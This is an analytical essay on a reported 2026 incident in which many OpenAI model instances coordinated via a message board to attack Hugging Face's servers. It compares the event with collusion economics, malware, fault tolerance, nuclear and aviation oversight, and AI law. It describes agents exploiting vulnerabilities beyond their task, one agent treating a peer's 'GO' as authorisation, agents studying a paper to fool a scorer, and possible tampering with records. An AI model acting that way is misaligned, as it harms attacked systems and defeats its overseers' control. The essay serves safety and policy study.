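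Agents can also change $f$. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. The agents weren't voting on anything, but a system built to tolerate faults in a third of its members would have been safe at the start of that morning and no longer safe later in the day. Computer scientists have studied attackers that take over different machines over time, but their proofs still require a limit on how many machines are faulty at once.

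### Conspirators who have to trust each other

Economists have a theory of what happens when employees conspire. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers an employer who hires a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The worker gains if the supervisor hides the answer, and can offer a bribe. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the employer. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that the worker might instead pay the supervisor in advance not to look.

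A simplified version shows what the employer can do about it. Let $G$ be the value of the secret to the worker. Bribes are awkward, because the two have to hide the payment and neither can go to court if the other cheats, so suppose the supervisor gets only a fraction $k$ of the bribe's value. The employer can keep the supervisor honest with a reward $R$ for reporting the truth, provided that

$$R \ge kG.$$

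If the secret is worth 100 and half of a bribe's value is lost, a reward of 50 is enough to keep the supervisor honest. The less the conspirators trust each other, the smaller that reward can be. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort try to explain these losses in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. In their model, the losses depend on how much there is to gain from colluding, how accurate the supervision is and how risk-averse the supervisor is.

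Authorities exploit the same weakness. The US Justice Department offers immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which gives every member a reason to worry about the others. In the 1990s Mark Whitacre, an executive at the food company Archer Daniels Midland, secretly recorded price-fixing meetings for the FBI, and the company paid a $100 million fine. Large conspiracies are especially fragile. If each of 700 people independently has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that they all keep quiet is

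$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than one in a thousand.

Seven hundred copies of one model are more like one person facing the same choice 700 times. If that person isn't inclined to inform on others, adding copies barely raises the chance of betrayal.

### Do copies lack these brakes?

The July agents seem to have cooperated with very little bargaining, since METR noticed no free-riding and few explicit trades. In one trade, two agents that had each stored an altered target program agreed to keep checking on each other's copies in case one of them crashed.

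Most agents that helped got nothing in return. One reasoned that keeping a newly found vulnerability to itself might be unfair to others with tasks and deadlines of their own. Another wondered whether a peer's success would raise its own score, and decided to help anyway because it had plenty of budget left. This is a problem for the economic theory, under which an employer should offer an agent more than the bribe, because there is no bribe to outbid when an agent keeps quiet for nothing.

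Some agents did show distrust. One considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, in case other agents rushed to use it and prompted somebody to fix the flaw. Another noticed that anyone could post under any name, and suspected a malicious impostor. Agents later adopted signatures, but these could not show that an author deserved trust.

The July agents had little to compete over. One agent's passing score did not reduce another's chances, and an agent lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery. OpenAI had also trained its main model to collaborate. Being copies may have made it easier for the agents to trust one another, since a copy could in principle use its own inclinations to predict what the others would do, while a person in a conspiracy has to guess. But about 5% of the attackers were instances of a different OpenAI model, so cooperation did not require identical copies.

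The pricing experiments suggest the opposite. The two GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' main experiment were also copies of one model, but each worked for a different firm. They watched each other's prices, responded to price cuts by cutting their own, and wrote about the danger of a price war. They didn't know that their rival was a copy, which may have mattered. But sharing weights evidently doesn't make agents generous when their instructions set them against each other.

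The restraints on coordination are probably weaker among copies of one model, but nobody has shown that they are absent. Researchers could investigate this by giving copies a shared message board and a test that only a few of them can pass. If the agents still shared their discoveries, that would show they help each other even when they have something to lose.

### Tribe or swarm?

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), Michael Morris thinks the human comparison is closer than most people realise. In a swarm, such as a column of ants or a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without needing a shared plan. Morris thinks the July agents behaved more like a tribe, which is held together by common knowledge. In his account, early humans first copied their peers, which created norms. They then imitated people with prestige, which encouraged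 sacrifice for the group, and finally preserved the ways of the past in institutions. He sees the same steps in the agents' rules about holds and vetoes, their risky experiments on behalf of others, and their signed messages.

Morris points out that a swarm has no leader to remove, but that a few compromised members can mislead all the others. A group that keeps records, checks identities and lets members veto a plan should be harder to mislead.

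METR's evidence supports part of this. Agents copied one another's mailboxes and followed precedent, and the agent that began the main board handed notes to a successor.

But the steps did not follow one another as neatly as Morris suggests, since that handover took place on the same morning as the first risky experiments. Morris also says that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, which transcripts cannot establish. Most of the agents whose motives METR classified did not mention helping others. The models also learned from human writing, which is full of committees, vetoes and signatures, so they may have been reusing human institutions rather than repeating the process that produced them.

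The group was also still fairly easy to mislead, as the false alarm about a wave of resets showed. "Tribe" describes how the agents organised their work better than "swarm" does, but that doesn't mean they had a tribe's loyalty or staying power.

### What none of the precedents combines

Four features of the July agents matter most for anyone hoping to borrow another field's methods.

| | Improvises ways around barriers | Members share the same weaknesses | Cooperates with little trust or payment | Has permission to be inside |
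|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing programs | No | Often | No, relies on punishment | Yes |
| Flash Crash programs | No | Partly | No shared aim | Yes |
| Human intruders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Conficker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Byzantine machines | Yes, in the worst case | No, by assumption | Yes, in the worst case | Yes |
| Human conspirators at work | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| July agents | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

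No single precedent has all four features, though each has appeared before. The July agents combined the unity of malicious software with the improvisation of human attackers, and they acted from inside a system that OpenAI had given them to use. The evidence for easy cooperation is the weakest, because it comes mainly from one incident with models that had practised working together.

The combination most weakens methods that rely on differences among the members of a group. Two-person rules, rewards for informers and majority votes all need someone who won't go along with the rest. Methods that keep agents away from what they could misuse don't need a dissenter, and they work as well against a thousand copies as against one, as long as the barrier holds.

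## What should safety practice do differently under each answer?

Everyone in the dispute would have removed the July agents' access to the shared package store, but they disagree about what to do after that. Sceptics, who see coordinating agents as another complex engineered system, would apply established methods more strictly. Proponents, who think the problem is new in kind, would do that too, but they would also stop relying on evidence that is sound only if agents act independently and behave the same way in use as in tests.

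| Activity | What sceptics recommend | What proponents add | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Turn each failure into a new test | Test whole groups of agents | Use realistic tools and run lengths |
| Separation | Remove shared services and close known channels | Limit the damage if agents communicate anyway | Give agents as few permissions as possible |
| Evidence for release | Write a safety case, as other industries do | Don't let the case depend on agents' independence or honesty | Let reviewers stop a run |
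| Investigation | Find the faults and the missed warnings | Find out how training produced the behaviour, and rerun the group | Keep records that agents can't alter |

### Testing

Developers usually test a model by running single agents on a set of tasks, and sceptics would improve these tests whenever a failure gets past them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. Aviation safety has improved in much the same way, but this method catches only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

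Proponents would also test agents in groups, and OpenAI has started to do so. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape from their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Because these teams are told to break out, the tests can show whether barriers keep agents from linking up, but not whether the models would try to link up unasked.

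Group tests give much less assurance for the same effort. If a system gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A developer that runs 10,000 agents separately and sees no failures can conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03% per agent. The same 10,000 agents make only eight groups of 1,200, and eight trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 31% per group.

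Groups of 50 would allow 200 trials and lower the limit to 1.5%. The main July message board had 53 agents within three hours, so a group of that size can keep a board going. But those 53 came from tens of thousands, and a random 50 might include no agent inclined to start a board. Developers could improve their chances of seeing the behaviour with very hard tasks and long runs, since OpenAI found that both made agents more likely to join.

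Researchers can test how an agent responds to pressure from others using only one real agent, because the other agents' messages can be scripted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised its task did not allow it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Other agents read the board and declined to take part. Researchers could send similar messages to thousands of isolated agents and count how many give in. OpenAI is already building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which makes sense under either answer.

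### Separation

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The changes caused significant cost and delay. By November its policy was to train frontier models without live internet access.

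Sceptics would recommend all of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports them, saying that attacking groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But it also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss. Proponents could therefore argue for a stricter rule, under which operators review permissions as though one agent held all of them.

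One agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but not open the records. A reviewer who checked them separately would probably approve both, but together they could leak every record. Sceptics would reply that this can happen only if the agents communicate, and would make sure they don't. That is easier and probably sufficient in a sealed test. In an office where both agents edit the same documents, nobody can guarantee that they won't communicate, so for the most sensitive data it is worth the extra restrictions to review their permissions as if one agent held them all.

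Both sides want several independent safeguards. OpenAI now puts untrusted code behind two separate layers of network isolation, which protects well against a chance fault in either. Agents that share discoveries are a harder test, because the layers are then independent only if learning to defeat one doesn't help defeat the other. OpenAI also argues that checking a defence once is not enough, and wants companies to keep attacking their own systems with AI agents. This implies that a barrier's past failure rate may not last.

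The company is developing tools to halt every run of a given kind at once. It also plans to make unauthorised coordination a formal reason to escalate an alert, a rule that might have stopped the run in June.

### Evidence for release

The July attack happened during a test, so a safety review just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

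Some of the guidelines address the management failures that sceptics emphasise. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Other guidelines address agents' influence over the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, and would track whether models recognise tests.

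These guidelines cover only training, not use by the company's staff or customers. But by November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

OpenAI thinks it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. This reason fits the sceptics' view, since it suggests that better understanding will eventually solve the problem. Proponents would add that agents may learn to falsify their records, which even a very complicated machine does not normally do.

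*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For an agent, that context includes how many other agents are running and what they share, so a safety case for ten agents does not cover a thousand. People who doubt that coordination is a new kind of problem could set limits on both and argue only for operation within them, as aircraft makers do with weight. People who think it is new would want a further argument that still holds if the agents coordinate, for instance that nothing within their reach is worth attacking.

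### Outside evaluators

People who write a safety case for their own system tend to believe it, as the Nimrod review found. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping that promise.

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October). They cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, has a conflict of interest because Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic,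 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest training run of this kind, Transluce will review its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of its models. The fourth, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

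- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, since finding no attempts means little if any attempts would have been invisible. None of the claims is specifically about coordination between agents.

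Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the messages on the German wiki, objects that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). thezvi adds that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

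This last gap matters most if the sceptics are right. In their view, OpenAI's main failure was that people saw warnings and let the tests continue. An evaluator would discover that by reading messages and interviewing staff. An evaluator who studied a training run instead could easily miss it.

### Investigating incidents

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder lists questions it thinks investigators should answer. Some would belong in any engineering inquiry, such as which safeguards were active and whether the planned repairs address the causes. Others matter more to people who see coordination as a new kind of safety problem, such as which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether agents would have been willing to do something worse.

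Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. Investigators can put a model back in the same situation many times, which gives them better evidence than aviation investigators have after a pilot dies in a crash. A group is harder to rerun than a single agent, because its behaviour may depend on which agent posts first. Investigators could estimate how often an attack follows from the same starting conditions, but might never reproduce the one that occurred.

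They also need better ways to understand what a group of AI systems is doing. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, admitted afterwards that he lacked good ways to do this (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

Logs from the systems that agents attack can help because the agents' developer doesn't control those logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga advises potential victims to keep such logs out of agents' reach and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Hugging Face's logs provided such a record in July. The executive has a commercial interest in the subject, but reported delays support the advice, such as the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia that an agent had breached a government website.

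Three US agencies published voluntary guidelines on 16 October for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit gaps frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so they can't assume that components are passive. The agencies also want companies to preserve models and test environments for investigators, and to restart a run only if senior leaders accept the risk (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The guideline on restarts might have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July, but only if the leaders had known about the message board.

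Smaller incidents may provide useful warnings. In September, OpenAI introduced rules that let any employee flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and request publication. In one of the first six cases it disclosed, models used a software repository as a message board. In another, agents shared files through a public website although their task limited them to local files (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

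### Could AI companies copy the nuclear industry?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest, and suggests that they learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years. The institute keeps its ratings confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account.

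This kind of peer review still mostly works when agents cooperate with each other, because it examines how people run a plant. Visitors from another AI company could have asked OpenAI's staff in June why they were letting the tests continue. But they would have been less able to tell whether agents were hiding something, because they would have relied largely on records that OpenAI's systems produced.

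The institute also shares lessons from one plant with the others, which works well for equipment. The stuck valve in Ohio was a good guide to what could happen in Pennsylvania. But the July agents studied a research paper to work out how the scorer might catch them, so a detailed report on how agents got past a barrier could help later agents get past it too. AI companies would probably have to share such reports privately and keep them out of training data.

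Commercial competition is the bigger obstacle. Most American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete directly. When OpenAI proposed shared safety thresholds, it argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post.

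Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. The institute repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, but it was the government regulator that shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. AI companies have no regulator with comparable powers.

### Could anyone investigate AI as aviation investigates crashes?

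The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence. It accepts technical help from manufacturers but writes its own analysis, and it does not decide legal liability. An AI board with these powers could have examined June as well as July, and published its findings, without OpenAI's permission. This independence does not depend on components being passive.

The board's technical methods assume that an aircraft can't rewrite its flight recorder. AI investigators could trust transcripts only if developers stored them where the agents couldn't alter them. The methods also assume that fixing a fault makes every aircraft of the same type safer. If developers block one route to coordination, agents may find another, so an AI board would have to recommend testing the repaired system against new attempts to coordinate, and repeating those tests whenever the model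 changes.

### Does the law regulate models or groups?

The European Union's AI Act assesses systemic risk one model at a time. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Neither article sets a threshold for the number of agents running together.

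The EU AI Act has some bearing on groups of AI systems. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, which could include using many copies at once. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which helps providers comply, also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A careful provider would therefore test groups, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

For the July attack, the stage of development may matter more than the unit. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the attackers were instances of an internal model. But Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so lawyers could argue about how much the exemption covers.

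California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also starts with a single model. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that such a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attack by a thousand copies of a model would probably count as one incident, since the copies share that model.

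California's Section 22757.13 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether that applies to agents that were mainly trying to deceive a scorer. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

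OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, applies its risk assessments to individual covered models, mostly those OpenAI has released. It also applies them to some internal use, where a model might get around oversight.

Assessing safety model by model works reasonably well for a group of copies, because one developer is responsible for all of them. It works badly when agents from several companies interact, because each developer could assess its own model competently without anyone assessing what the agents might do together. The US agencies' guidelines define a control incident as the work of "one or more" agents, which recognises groups, but the guidelines are voluntary. A binding rule would have to make somebody responsible for the mixed group, perhaps the company that runs the service where the agents interact.
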